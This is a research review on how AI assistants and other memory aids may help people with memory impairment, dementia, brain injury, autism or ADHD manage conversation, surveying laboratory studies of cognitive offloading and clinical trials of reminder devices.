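# AI assistance in conversation for people with memory difficulties or neurodivergence, and the evidence on cognitive offloading

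## What conversation demands and what an assistant can supply

An AI assistant can help a person talk with other people by recording what someone said and providing it later, suggesting a reply, commenting on the tone of a message, or playing a conversation partner for practice. Such help may matter most to people with memory impairment and to neurodivergent people, whose minds work differently from most people's. Neurodivergent here mainly refers to autistic people and people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Much of this help is a form of cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head, such as a note, a phone or an AI, to reduce the mental work of a task. It is still unclear how far the help lets these people keep up conversations, and whether relying on it weakens memory or social skill.

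### One short exchange

Suppose a retired man meets a neighbour outside a shop. He recognises her face but has forgotten her name and what they last talked about, a week ago, when she told him her husband was waiting for scan results. When she says, "We got the results. It isn't good," he has to reply quickly.

What he has lost from last week belongs to episodic memory, the memory for particular events, while her name is closer to semantic memory, or factual knowledge. In *Classic and recent advances in understanding amnesia*, Allen (2018) also distinguishes recall, bringing a detail back, from recognition, the sense of having met something before, and notes that amnesia usually damages recall more. This is how the man can be sure he knows her but recall nothing about her. His lapses are common. In *Memory-related subjective cognitive symptoms in the adult population*, a survey in Leipzig,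 about half of the adults who complained of failing memory had more trouble than ten years earlier with the content of recent conversations, and slightly more than half had more trouble with names.

He also needs working memory, the ability to hold and use a small amount of information at once, to keep her words in mind while he prepares his reply. If he offers to drive the couple to the hospital on Thursday, he will need prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something planned.

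Then he has to work out why she is telling him this. *Timing in Conversation* (Meyer, 2023) describes the listener's job as identifying an utterance's gist and its speech act, such as a request, question or statement. A tourist who asks whether you know the way to the station is requesting directions. The neighbour's words have the form of a report, but she probably wants sympathy. Because he has forgotten the scan, the man also cannot tell whose results she means. A stranger could sensibly ask "What results?", but the question would be painful coming from him. Psychologists use the term "common ground" for the knowledge that two speakers share and can leave unsaid. The models that *Direct and indirect linguistic measures of common ground in dialogue studies* reviews tie its use to memory systems, including episodic memory.

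Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, put the usual gap between speakers at around 200 milliseconds, while producing speech takes more than 600. A simple sentence can take a second or more to prepare. Meyer argues that people manage by planning a reply while the other person is still talking, holding it in working memory and saying it as the turn ends. This splits their attention, and incoming speech makes planning slower and more prone to error, even when the speaker is trying to ignore it. An unexpectedly long pause can also convey something, such as reluctance.

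Speakers have some leeway in timing. They can start with "Well..." and plan the rest as they go, and ordinary talk is full of hesitations and overlaps. Meyer also warns that laboratory tasks, in which people often name pictures alone, differ a good deal from conversation. "Oh no, I'm so sorry" is easy for the man to say and would be right, but he needs the facts for his next sentence. An assistant has perhaps a second or two to supply them, and if it speaks them into his ear, it adds to the speech he is already trying to follow.

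### Which conditions affect which part

Mild cognitive impairment is a measurable decline in memory or thinking that leaves everyday independence largely intact. Bizilj Schmidt, Isbel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Technology Perspectives of Older Adults With Mild Cognitive Impairment*, distinguish an amnestic form, in which memory declines, alone or along with other abilities, from a non-amnestic form, which spares memory but affects other abilities such as language or planning. A man with the non-amnestic form might remember the scan but be unable to find the word for it. The condition affects up to 20% of people over 65, but clinicians have no agreed test score at which it begins. *Conventional and neuropsychological criteria for mild cognitive impairment show similar prognostic value* cites estimates that between 14% and 56% of people with the condition return to normal cognition.

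Dementia impairs memory, thinking and the ability to carry out daily activities, and it gets worse over time. Its symptoms vary with the disease that causes it. The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Dementia* (2026), lists trouble following conversations and finding words among the early signs. Some people also become less interested in others' emotions. In *A Million Miles From How They Used to be*, a set of focus groups on conversation and dementia by Stirling, Jones and Beeke (2025), one participant said, "I am able to have a conversation, but I won't remember it." Others lost track of what they were saying halfway through an answer, or could not find the words.

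Amnesia is a profound loss of memory, with causes that include head injury, viral infection and lack of oxygen. According to Allen, damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, consistently impairs episodic memory and largely spares immediate memory. A patient may repeat a string of digits correctly but remember almost none of them after half a minute of distraction. Such a patient could reply to a neighbour's remark but could not connect it to what happened last week. Even replying to the remark may be difficult, since *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* describes patients who have trouble working out whom a pronoun refers to within a sentence or two.

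Brain injury can disrupt conversation even in people without amnesia. In *Lived experience of cognitive-communication changes for people with acquired brain injury*, Behn, Christensen and colleagues (2026) estimate that about two-thirds of people have communication difficulties after such an injury. People in the studies they reviewed described replying slowly and forgetting what they had meant to say, while relatives described them missing signs that a listener was bored or offended. The diagnosis predicts little about any one person. *The Value of Patient Registries to Advance Basic and Translational Research* notes that the term "traumatic brain injury" describes at best how the injury happened, and that patterns of strength and weakness vary widely.

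WHO's *Autism* (2025) describes autism as a diverse group of conditions related to the development of the brain, with abilities and needs that vary and can change over time. *A meta-analysis of working memory in individuals with autism spectrum disorders* (Habib, Harris and colleagues, 2019) found that working memory is lower on average in autistic people. Episodic memory is often no different. Most of the comparisons of older adults in *Cognitive and Cerebral Aging Research in Autism* show no difference between autistic and non-autistic people, though results across all ages are mixed. So an autistic man may remember the scan well. He is more likely to have difficulty reading emotions and intentions, although *The Effect of Virtual Reality–Based Social Cognitive Training for Autistic Adults* stresses that profiles differ from person to person. Test scores are also a weak guide to conversation.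 *Judging meaning* notes that autistic people can do reasonably well on tests of social reasoning and still have substantial difficulty in live interaction. This may be partly because autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, a view known as the double empathy problem.

In ADHD, inattention, hyperactivity and impulsivity exceed what is usual for a person's age and interfere with daily life. Two of its core symptoms, talking excessively and finding it hard to wait for a turn, affect conversation directly. *Narrative and Non-Narrative Discourse Skills in ADHD Across the Lifespan* (Hill, Wells and Chen, 2025) also reports frequent changes of topic and less coherent speech, but most of the studies it covers looked at children telling stories, so the conversation of adults with ADHD remains poorly understood. Not everyone with ADHD has memory difficulties. *Cognitive Profiles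 are Better Predictors of Literacy Attainment Than Diagnostic Outcomes* cites one sample of children with ADHD in which 62% had difficulty with working memory, and another in which nearly a fifth had no significant difficulty on any of nine cognitive tasks.

A diagnosis, then, is a poor basis for choosing an aid. A device that supplies the neighbour's name and a reminder about the scan could help the man with amnesia, but it would not help someone who remembers both and cannot tell what the neighbour wants from him.

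### Four kinds of help

The most direct help an assistant can give is to recall stored facts. A conversational memory assistant is an AI system that records speech, stores it as text and returns details from it on request or unprompted. *Memoro* (Zulfikar, Chan and Maes, 2024) describes one built with a headset and a large language model (an AI system that processes and generates text). The paper cites earlier work in which most memory complaints arose in conversation. The wearer can press a button and ask a question aloud, or press it mid-sentence and let the system infer what is missing. For example, a shopper who says "I have bought eggs and bread but need to buy" and presses the button hears "bananas". The man outside the shop would have reason to prefer the second method, since asking aloud for his neighbour's name would reveal that he had forgotten it. With either method, the device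 can help him only if it recorded their conversation last week.

Another kind of help is prompting or checking during an exchange. The assistant suggests what to say, interprets what the other person meant, or reads a message before the user sends it. Relatives and friends have long done this without software. The partners in Behn and colleagues' review supplied key words, gave reminders, summarised conversations and explained why a remark had been inappropriate. An assistant on the man's phone might suggest that his neighbour wants comfort more than questions. For autistic users, following such advice can become masking, which is hiding autistic traits or imitating non-autistic behaviour to be accepted.

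An assistant can help before the conversation, through rehearsal. The user practises with an AI that plays a neighbour, an employer or a date, and then has the real conversation alone. How much this helps depends on generalisation, meaning whether the skill carries over from practice to ordinary life. The man could practise responding to bad news in general, though not to this particular news.

Finally, an AI can replace the human partner. The man avoids his neighbour and goes home to talk to a chatbot, where he doesn't have to answer within a fraction of a second and can repeat himself without causing offence. He may enjoy it and may feel less lonely that afternoon. But talking fluently with a chatbot is no evidence that he could manage the conversation outside the shop.

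These kinds of help differ in how much they involve offloading. *Individual differences in cognitive offloading* (Meyerhoff, Grinschgl and colleagues, 2021) follows the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert in defining offloading as physical action that reduces the mental processing a task requires. Examples include setting an alarm for a cake in the oven and using any external memory aid, meaning an object or device that stores or prompts what a person would otherwise have to remember. A woman in Stirling and colleagues' focus groups already relied on text reminders that followed conversations with her children, and woke at night to check them. A conversational memory assistant does the same job with less effort from the user. A prompt about what the neighbour wants offloads social judgement, but most of the relevant research is on memory. Rehearsal is training, because the user does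 more mental work now in the hope of less difficulty later, and replacement changes the task altogether.

### With the aid and without it

Aided performance is how well a person does with an aid available, and unaided ability is how well the same person does without it. Meyerhoff and colleagues describe much the same contrast with an older pair of phrases, "effects with technology" and "effects of technology", where the second means the effects that remain after a person has used the technology.

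An invented case shows why recall needs to be measured both with and without the device. Suppose the man can recall three of ten details from last week's conversations without a device and eight with it. After six months of daily use, he still recalls eight with it but only two without it. Only the unaided score shows the decline, and it does not show the cause, because a man with a progressive dementia might have gone from three to two anyway. Researchers can separate the effect of the device from the effect of the disease only by following similar people who did not have the device. In mild cognitive impairment, they can also make the opposite error and credit the device with a recovery that would have happened without it.

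How much a fall in unaided ability matters depends on how much of that ability the person could otherwise have kept or gained. If encephalitis has destroyed a man's hippocampus, practice at remembering conversations is unlikely to restore what he lost, and rehabilitation often works by substituting intact abilities for damaged ones. He may well become dependent on an assistant, in the sense that he is worse off without it, but that alone does not make the assistant harmful. The practical risks are that the battery runs out or the assistant gives a wrong answer. A wrong answer is worse because he can't check it against his own memory.

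A nineteen-year-old with ADHD might still be learning to tell whether a friend wants advice or just a listener. An assistant that tells him every time may get him through each conversation but deprive him of practice, or it may teach him to tell for himself. His performance with the assistant would look the same either way. People also disagree about what autistic users should learn, because if autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, getting better at imitating non-autistic speech is a questionable goal.

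Many people fall between these two cases. Someone with mild cognitive impairment still has much of the ability that an aid would take over, and so could lose more through disuse than the man with encephalitis. Some learning is possible even with severe amnesia. Allen describes people who lost episodic memory at birth or in infancy and still acquired factual knowledge over the years.

### What each kind of study can establish

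| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | Whether an aid causes a change on a set task, because the experimenter decides who gets it | Whether the change appears in daily life, or in people unlike the volunteers |
| Clinical trial | Whether people who receive an aid or training do better than similar people who do not | Whether the gain outlasts the trial |
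| Prototype test | Whether people can operate a device, and their aided performance in a session or two | Unaided ability, and whether anyone keeps using it |
| User accounts | What people use, why, and which benefits and harms matter to them | How common these are, and what caused them |
| Long-term or population study | Whether use and later decline go together over years | Which came first, since people with failing memory have more reason to use aids |

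A waitlist control group receives nothing until the trial ends, and then gets the treatment. Comparison with such a group can show that a programme helped, but the benefit may have come from attention or expectation rather than the AI. Averages can also mislead when people in a group differ as much as those with memory difficulties or neurodivergence do. A careful study of a single patient can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens.

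Users' own accounts are less reliable when their condition affects self-knowledge. Some of the people with brain injury in Behn and colleagues' review reported no difficulty with conversation, while their relatives described a great deal. If researchers ask only the user whether an assistant helped, they may miss what the other person in the conversation noticed.

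## Laboratory experiments on cognitive offloading

Most volunteers in laboratory experiments on offloading have been healthy students, and the tasks have involved letters, pictures or numbered circles, with no conversation. But the experiments are a good way to answer the narrower question of whether people remember less of something when an aid stores it for them.

### The Pattern Copy Task

In the Pattern Copy Task, a person copies an arrangement of pictures on a tablet. The original arrangement (the model) and an empty grid are in separate windows, and only one is visible at a time. The person studies the model, switches to the grid, drags in as many pictures as they can remember from a supply below, and goes back for another look. Someone who looks often and places only a picture or two each time is relying more on the screen and less on memory than someone who studies the model for longer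 and then places seven. The number of looks therefore serves as a measure of offloading, and an experimenter can reduce it by making each look take more time or effort.

In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) had 172 students each copy 20 grid arrangements of 12 everyday objects, such as clothes and kitchenware. The arrangement they were copying opened immediately for half of the students and after two seconds for the other half. The students then did two short working memory tests, which served as a delay, followed by an unexpected memory test. They saw each grid again, empty, beside its 12 original pictures and 12 new ones, and had to rebuild the arrangement.

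Students who had the two-second wait opened the model 2.3 times per arrangement on average, compared with 3.6 times for the others, and placed more pictures correctly after their first look (7.2 compared with 5.5). They took longer per arrangement, 55 seconds compared with 49, even after the researchers subtracted the waiting time. Both groups made about one error in every five arrangements. In the surprise test, the students who had waited put 7.1 of the 12 pictures in the right place, compared with 5.9 for the others.

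The students might have remembered more because they used the two seconds to rehearse what they had seen. Grinschgl and colleagues checked this statistically and found that the change in offloading accounted for most of the difference in memory. That analysis is only suggestive, because the students still chose how often to look. Within each group, students who placed more pictures after the first look also did much better in the surprise test, with correlations of about 0.8. This could mean that offloading weakens memory, but students with good memories would also need fewer looks and score higher.

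### Knowing that a test is coming

The surprise matters because people may treat information differently if they expect to need it later. In a second experiment, with 172 new students and eight pictures per arrangement, Grinschgl and colleagues told half of the students in advance about the memory test. In a third, again with 172 students, they controlled offloading directly. Half of the students could look and copy as they liked, while the rest could place only one picture per look and so needed at least 12 looks for each arrangement.

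| Experiment | How students copied | Pictures in the right place, no warning | Pictures in the right place, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second (8 pictures) | Model opened immediately | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Second (8 pictures) | Model opened after two seconds | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Third (12 pictures) | Free to choose | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Third (12 pictures) | One picture per look | 1.8 | 4.2 |

In the second experiment, students who knew about the test looked at the model less often, studied it for longer the first time, and later remembered about one more picture than students who did not know. Easy offloading still led to worse memory among the students who knew, since those who had to wait to see the model did better on the test than those who could see it immediately.

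The third experiment gives the clearest evidence that offloading itself can reduce memory. Without a warning, students who had to copy one picture at a time remembered fewer than two positions out of 12. Students who copied this way after a warning did almost as well as those who could copy freely, but were slightly worse at remembering which pictures had appeared. So heavy offloading did not prevent learning in people who were trying to learn. Extra time may explain part of the improvement, because the warned students spent 45 seconds on each arrangement and the unwarned ones 35. Among students who could copy freely, the warning did not significantly change the number of looks or the memory score. This conflicts with the second experiment, and Grinschgl and colleagues draw no strong conclusion from the discrepancy.

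Ordinary conversation is more like the unwarned condition. Few people try to memorise what a neighbour says in a chat, and recording the chat gives them even less reason to. If the third experiment is a guide, someone who uses a recorder but also tries to remember might lose little. But an experiment with pictures on a tablet can't show whether people could keep up that effort while also taking part in a conversation.

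### When a reminder is worth using

The Pattern Copy Task concerns things a person has just seen. The psychologist Sam Gilbert designed a different task to study offloading in prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later. The player drags ten numbered circles to the bottom of a box in numerical order, but must drag one or more of them elsewhere, such as number 3 to the top. The player can keep this instruction in mind or move circle 3 close to the top edge at the start as a reminder. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) compares this to leaving an object by the front door to remember it in the morning.

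The delays last only seconds, so the task may have little to do with real life. To check, Gilbert offered participants small payments for visiting a web page on set days over the following week. *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment* reports that scores on the circles task only weakly predicted who would remember to visit the page.

In a later version of the task, players earn 10 points for each instruction they carry out from memory and fewer if they use reminders. The lower amount varies between 1 and 9 points, as *Intention offloading* describes. On some rounds, players cannot choose whether to use reminders, which lets the researchers measure each person's accuracy with and without them.

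From those two accuracies the researchers can work out the best choice. Call unaided accuracy u, aided accuracy a, and the offer for using reminders x points. Memory earns 10 × u points per instruction on average, and reminders earn x × a. The player should use reminders when

x × a > 10 × u, or equivalently when x > 10 × u / a.

A person who is right 95% of the time with reminders and 55% of the time without has a threshold of 5.5 / 0.95, or about 5.8 points, and so earns more with reminders at offers of 6 points and above. A second person who is just as accurate with reminders but only 30% accurate from memory has a threshold of 3 / 0.95, or about 3.2 points, and earns more with reminders from 4 points upwards. At an offer of 5 points, reminders would earn either of them 4.75 points per instruction. The first person should refuse that offer because they would earn 5.5 points from memory,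 while the second should take it because they would earn only 3.

These accuracies are realistic. In *Microstructural organization of superior longitudinal fasciculus and cingulum bundle*, participants averaged 96% with reminders and 60% without.

The value of an aid also depends on its reliability. By the same formula, if the first person's reminders worked only 60% of the time, the threshold would rise to about 9.2 points, and none of the offers in the game would be worth taking. A person with poor memory has reason to put up with a slow or awkward aid, but a person with fairly good memory gains little from an unreliable one. In a conversation, the main drawbacks of consulting a device are a pause and some divided attention. The man outside the shop would do well to accept them if he would otherwise remember his neighbour's news three times in ten.

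However, the rule counts only the points available now, and gives no value to anything a person might learn by trying to remember.

### How people decide

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows their own u and a, so people have to guess. Psychologists call a person's monitoring and control of their own thinking "metacognition", and the important part here is how far people trust their memory.

*A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading* (Hu, Luo and Fleming, 2019) reports four experiments on offloading with word pairs. In the first, 27 adults learned three lists of 40 pairs. Half of the pairs were easy because the two words were related, and the rest were hard because they were not. After each pair, participants could save it to the computer, up to a limit of 20 per list. In the later test, they gained 20 points for a right answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. On half of the questions, they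 could give up 3 points for help, which showed them the first two letters of the answer if they had saved that pair.

A right answer scored 40 points more than a wrong one, and using help took away 3 points, so help raised the expected score whenever it increased the chance of success by more than 3/40, or 7.5 percentage points. Participants mostly behaved sensibly. They saved the hard pairs more often, and their confidence in their memory predicted whether they would use the saved information.

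In Gilbert's task, where using reminders reduces the points earned for each item, people tend to underestimate how much they will remember, and they consistently use reminders more than their scores justify. In one experiment that Gilbert and colleagues review, researchers changed participants' confidence directly. For the same level of performance, they praised some participants and told others that there was room for improvement. They also varied the difficulty of the practice rounds. Both changes affected confidence, and people used fewer reminders as they became more confident, while their accuracy stayed the same. Later attempts to shift reminder use in this way have had mixed results, though *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* reports more success with training.

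Low confidence only partly explains the overuse of reminders. Participants who received both praise and easy practice became overconfident, yet they still used reminders too often. Sachdeva and Gilbert suspected that people were also avoiding mental effort. When they paid participants for good performance, participants overused reminders less but did not stop. Habit also plays a part. Scarampi and Gilbert made people use either reminders or memory in a first phase, then let them choose. People tended to continue with the method they had been using.

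Some people never think of using an aid. Boldt and Gilbert explained a reminder strategy to one group and left another to discover it. Some in the second group did, but they used it less than the first group did. An assistant that waits to be asked also helps only if its owner thinks to use it. This may be a bigger problem for someone who does not notice that their memory is failing and so sees no reason to ask.

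The evidence is mixed on whether people with low working memory capacity offload more than others. Morrison and Richmond (2020), in *Offloading items from memory*, read out lists of 2 to 10 letters to 114 students, who had to repeat them in order. In one block of trials, the students could write the letters down. Writing helped with lists of six letters or more. It made no difference at four, and the minority who wrote down lists of two did slightly worse. Risko and Dunn had earlier found that people with poorer memory wrote more often, but in Morrison and Richmond's experiment, working memory capacity predicted neither how often students wrote nor how much they gained from having the choice.

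Meyerhoff and colleagues did find a link between memory capacity and offloading when they gave 65 students both the Pattern Copy Task and the reminder task on two consecutive days. Students with lower capacity looked at the model pattern more often on both days. The link was weaker for reminders and statistically significant only on the second day. Each student's tendency to offload was stable from one day to the next, but students who offloaded a lot in one task did not reliably do so in the other. If that holds more widely, keeping a careful calendar is a poor predictor of whether someone would use a conversational memory assistant.

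The people who offload most may not be those who gain most from it. *Individual Differences in Working Memory Capacity Predict Benefits to Memory* (Ball et al., 2022) found that students with higher capacity did better when they had to rely on memory, but that this advantage disappeared when reminders were available. Gilbert's rule predicts something like this, because people who remember less unaided have more to gain. Morrison and Richmond's letter task did not show the same pattern. Both studies tested students, and the differences in memory among students are far smaller than the difference between a typical student and a person with amnesia, so neither study settles the question for patients.

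### When the stored copy is missing or wrong

In 2011 Sparrow, Liu and Wegner reported what became known as the "Google effect". People typed trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer had saved the statements later remembered fewer of them than those who believed it had erased them. Telling people in advance about the memory test made no difference, which is hard to reconcile with the recovery that Grinschgl and colleagues saw in their third experiment.

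In a large 2018 replication project, Camerer and colleagues repeated one experiment from the 2011 paper, on whether hard questions make people think of computers, and did not find the effect. They did not repeat the experiment on saved statements, so their failure to replicate does not settle whether that result holds. Work by Kelly and Risko supports it, since people who expected to have a written word list at the test remembered fewer of the words when the list was unexpectedly unavailable.

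Taking photographs can similarly weaken memory. Morrison and Richmond describe a study in which museum visitors had poorer memory for objects they had photographed than for objects they had only looked at. Soares and Storm later found the same effect in people who did not expect to see their photographs again. The reason may simply be that taking a picture interrupts looking. A wearable recorder that runs by itself would avoid that interruption, though its owner might still make less effort to remember.

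Dupont, Zhu and Gilbert found that people mostly set reminders for the intentions that earned the most money. This is sensible, but if the reminders disappear, people are left remembering mainly what mattered least. For example, the man outside the shop might ask his device to store the news about the scan and rely on his own memory for the weather.

The stored information can also be wrong. Richmond, Kearley and colleagues (2023) note in *Take a load off* that people recall more false items when experimenters have altered the external store than when they rely on memory alone. An assistant that mishears a name accidentally creates the same problem.

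Richmond and colleagues also tested partial notes. Their participants studied invented facts about drugs, each naming two medicines and the symptom they cause together, and could write down only part of each fact. People did better with partial notes than with memory alone, and better still with full notes. For someone who still remembers some of a conversation, a one-word cue might be enough to bring back the rest, and it would take less time to hear than a full summary.

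### Effects on memory for other things

Saving one thing can make it easier to learn another. Gilbert and colleagues describe an experiment by Storm and Stone in which people who saved one list of words before studying a second list remembered the second list better. Dupont and colleagues found that when people set reminders for high-value intentions, they remembered more of the low-value ones. If this applied to conversation, a listener who trusted a device to save the first half of a story might take in the second half better.

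A recent experiment looked for such a benefit over a longer period and did not find it. Silva, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *Between Alarms and Scheduling*, asked 152 students to send an email at 7 p.m. two days later. One group set a reminder such as an alarm, another scheduled the email to go out automatically, and the third had to rely on memory. All the students then watched a three-minute news report, not knowing they would have to recall it. The email arrived within 15 minutes of 7 p.m. from 84% of the students who set a reminder, 92% of those who scheduled it and 37% of those who relied on memory.

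Not having to remember the email made no significant difference to how much of the unrelated news report the students recalled. Silva and colleagues suggest that the students may have used any spare capacity for other things, such as mind-wandering, because they had no reason to study the video.

The scheduled emails also show that people with an aid can complete a task without remembering it, since a student could have forgotten the whole arrangement within the hour and still succeeded. The four students in the scheduling group who failed may have made a mistake in the scheduling or had a technical fault, and they had little reason to check. Over the two days, students with either aid thought about the task less often than students without one. They were also more confident, although the scheduling group's confidence was in the software.

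### Older adults and autistic adults

Older people generally do worse than younger people on laboratory tests of prospective memory, so they have more to gain from reminders. Scarampi and Gilbert gave the circle task to people aged 18 to 30 and people aged 65 to 84. Without reminders, the older group did worse, especially when they had three instructions to remember. They still did worse when reminders were available. They used reminders only slightly more than the younger group, a difference that could have been due to chance, and overestimated how well they would do without help.

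A follow-up by Tsai and colleagues used the version with points. This time the older adults set more reminders than the younger ones. However, the younger adults set more than would have earned them the most points, while the older adults showed no significant bias in either direction. The older adults used more reminders because they needed them more, so counting reminders alone would have wrongly suggested that they were over-reliant.

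In *A Meta-Analysis and Critical Review of Prospective Memory in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Landsiedel, Williams and Abbot-Smith (2017) found that autistic people had a large impairment in prospective memory when they had to act at a particular time, but only a small one when an event prompted them. Remembering to phone a friend at six is a task of the first kind, and remembering to pass on a message when the friend walks in is a task of the second. If somebody sets a timed alert, it turns the first kind of task into the second.

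Gilbert and colleagues compared 28 autistic adults with 24 similar non-autistic adults. They report that the autistic adults, like the older adults in Scarampi and Gilbert's experiment, did not fully make up for their memory difficulties when they could set reminders. The autistic group remembered fewer instructions unaided, and their ratings of their own memory reflected this. Yet when reminders were available, they set no more than the other group, and if anything slightly fewer. Similarly, in a study by Redshaw and colleagues, children under nine knew that three instructions were harder to remember than one, but set reminders equally often for both.

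The older adults in Scarampi and Gilbert's experiment might have used more reminders if someone had shown them how often they forgot. That would not obviously help the autistic group, who already knew. An assistant that offers information unprompted might suit them better, because they would not have to set reminders themselves. This is speculation from a small experiment, and Gilbert's task involves no social interaction. A prompt that helps someone who is dragging circles could be distracting or unwelcome in a conversation.

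### Forgetting an item and losing memory

The surprise tests described above measure memory only for the particular pictures, words or statements that people offloaded. A person who cannot recall a phone number because it is in their phone has not necessarily become worse at remembering numbers. To show that memory itself had declined, an experimenter would need to give people new material, with no aid at any stage, and find that those who had used an aid earlier learned or remembered less of it.

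Grinschgl and colleagues' experiments include a rough check of whether offloading harms later unaided performance, because the students took the two working memory tests after the copying task. Students who had offloaded more because the model opened immediately did no worse on either test than students who had to wait. Students who had to copy one picture at a time also did no worse than those who could choose. In the reminder task, Scarampi and Gilbert likewise found that earlier use of reminders had no effect on later unaided memory. These sessions lasted about an hour or less, so they tested for immediate effects, not the effects of years of daily use.

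Reminders may deprive people of practice, even over a short period. Setionago (2026), in *Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills*, reports on new research suggesting that people who rely on reminders get less opportunity to learn to remember future tasks unaided. Missing a chance to improve is different from losing an existing ability, but either would leave a person with a lower unaided score than they could have had. More direct evidence comes from experiments in which people work with an AI and later do the task alone.

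The results from students probably apply only partly to people with memory difficulties. The arithmetic of Gilbert's rule applies to anyone, so the case for using a reliable aid is stronger when memory is poor. The amount people would forget because of offloading is much less certain. Students who offloaded freely in the first Pattern Copy experiment lost about one picture in 12, but they had good memories to begin with. A person with severe amnesia might remember almost none of the pictures in either condition, while someone with mild cognitive impairment could lose as much as the students did, or more.

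The student experiments are an even weaker guide for people with ADHD or brain injury. Silva and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a neurological or psychiatric condition. The reminders also worked only because the students set them up when told to and acted on the alert two days later. An easily distracted person may silence the alarm and forget the email a moment later. Scheduling the email in advance could work far better for that person than a reminder, even though the two worked about equally well for the students.

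## Clinical trials of memory aids in people with memory impairment

Since the 1990s, researchers have given pagers, phones and tablets to people with brain injury, mild cognitive impairment or dementia, mostly to help them take medicine and keep appointments. Trials of conversation aids are fewer and smaller, and most tested a paper book. The reminder trials are also relevant because in one of them, researchers later took the aid away and measured how people managed without it.

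### Reminders for everyday tasks

The NeuroPage service sends people short messages at agreed times, originally by pager and later by text. Staff enter the messages, so the user only has to notice the alert and act on it. This avoids a problem found in laboratory studies, where older adults and autistic adults did not set enough reminders to make up for their forgetting.

In 2001, Wilson and colleagues reported a crossover trial of the NeuroPage pager with 143 people aged 8 to 83. Most had had a head injury or a stroke, and all had problems with memory, attention, planning or organisation. After two weeks of baseline measurement, some participants received the pager straight away and gave it back seven weeks later, while the others waited seven weeks before they received it.

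More than 80% of those who completed the trial managed everyday activities, such as looking after themselves, taking medicine and keeping appointments, significantly better with the pager than at baseline. Most of them were still doing significantly better seven weeks after returning the pager.

If reliance on the pager had weakened their memory for these tasks, they should have done worse once it was gone. A plausible explanation is that the pager helped them form habits. Someone reminded to take tablets at breakfast every day for seven weeks may start to treat breakfast itself as the cue. If so, they got better at particular routines, and there is no reason to expect them to remember a new errand any better. Conversation has few such routines, since a neighbour's news is different each week. Most participants also had injuries that do not get steadily worse, so the result may not hold in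 dementia.

Scullin and colleagues (2022), in *Using smartphone technology to improve prospective memory functioning*, tested smartphones as memory aids with 52 people who had mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia and averaged 75 years old. For four weeks, half used a reminder app and half used a voice recorder app to record what they meant to do. The researchers also set participants tasks, such as phoning the laboratory on certain days.

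In a trial comparing a reminder app with a voice recorder app, participants reported large improvements in remembering everyday intentions. The trial had no group without an app, so some of the improvement could have come from the attention and training. Participants succeeded on about 52% of the set tasks. The reminder app group did better in the first week, and the voice recorder group did better in the fourth. That reversal was modest and could be due to chance, but it may also reflect practice, since people who record an intention have to say it aloud and may listen to it again.

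People who used their app more did better on the set tasks, and their relatives or other care partners reported more improvement in daily activities. This held after the researchers allowed for age, cognitive ability and experience with smartphones. However, more motivated people could have both used the app more and tried harder. The University of Texas at Austin describes a follow-on trial with 200 people, meant to test whether the benefits are real and whether they last.

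Smaller studies had similar results. Hackett, Lehman and colleagues (2020) tested a phone app in the laboratory with ten people who had mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia (*SmartPrompt Reminder Application Improves Everyday Task Completion and Reduces Inefficient Behaviors*). Participants completed more tasks and did less checking with the app. *Metamemory*, a review of ways to improve memory, describes an experiment by El Haj and colleagues with 22 people who had Alzheimer's disease. Those with a smartphone calendar missed fewer planned events than those with a paper one.

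The most useful meta-analysis of this work, *Preserving prospective memory in daily life* (2021), covers 73 studies and 3,749 people, including healthy middle-aged and older adults as well as patients. It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores.

| Type of help | Effect on prospective memory (g) | Share of studies with a realistic memory test |
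|---|---|---|
| External memory aid | 0.81 | 84% |
| Cognitive training | 0.54 | 20% |
| Mnemonic strategy | 0.45 | 14% |
| Combination | 0.25 | 50% |

An effect of 0.81 would put the average person with an aid ahead of about 79% of people without one, if scores follow a bell curve. But many of the studies of external aids were small case series, which tend to give less reliable estimates than large randomised trials. The comparison with training is also not quite fair, because researchers usually test an external aid while the person is using it, but test training when the person has only their own memory.

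Until recently, the evidence on memory aids for people with dementia was very limited. In *Assistive technology for memory support in dementia*, Van der Roest, Wenborn and colleagues (2017) found no trials good enough to include in their review. In *Electronic Memory Aids for People With Dementia Experiencing Prospective Memory Loss*, King and Dwan (2019) included weaker designs and found 16 studies, but still judged that the benefits were not well established.

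### A large trial over eighteen months

Ghani, Thant and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of the Digital App “Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology for Mild Dementia”*, report a far larger trial. They randomised 1,078 people with mild cognitive impairment in Spain and Sweden, each with a relative or friend who helped them. Half received ordinary care, and the other half received ordinary care plus a tablet with an app. The app gave reminders about medicine and appointments, and included photographs and games meant to exercise memory and thinking.

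The app did not clearly improve quality of life. After 18 months, the group with the app scored 0.75 points higher on a scale that runs from 13 to 52. The difference was statistically significant, but it was only about 0.15 of a standard deviation, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect an effect of 0.2. In the analysis they had originally planned, which compared how much each group had changed, the difference was 0.32 points and could easily have been due to chance. About 40% of participants had dropped out.

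The reminders did not reliably change how people took their medicine either. At 18 months, an estimated 47% of the app group and 39% of the others were taking both tracked drugs as prescribed, but the difference was not statistically significant. At 12 months, the app group's rate had been slightly lower than the others'.

The app's effect on cognition is more relevant to the question of dependence. The researchers expected it to improve scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory, attention and language marked out of 30, but it made no detectable difference. After 18 months, the average score was 25.4 with the app and 25.3 without it. The margin of error makes a harm of more than about 0.3 of a point unlikely among those who stayed in the trial. Both groups lost ability in daily tasks such as shopping and managing money at about the same rate.

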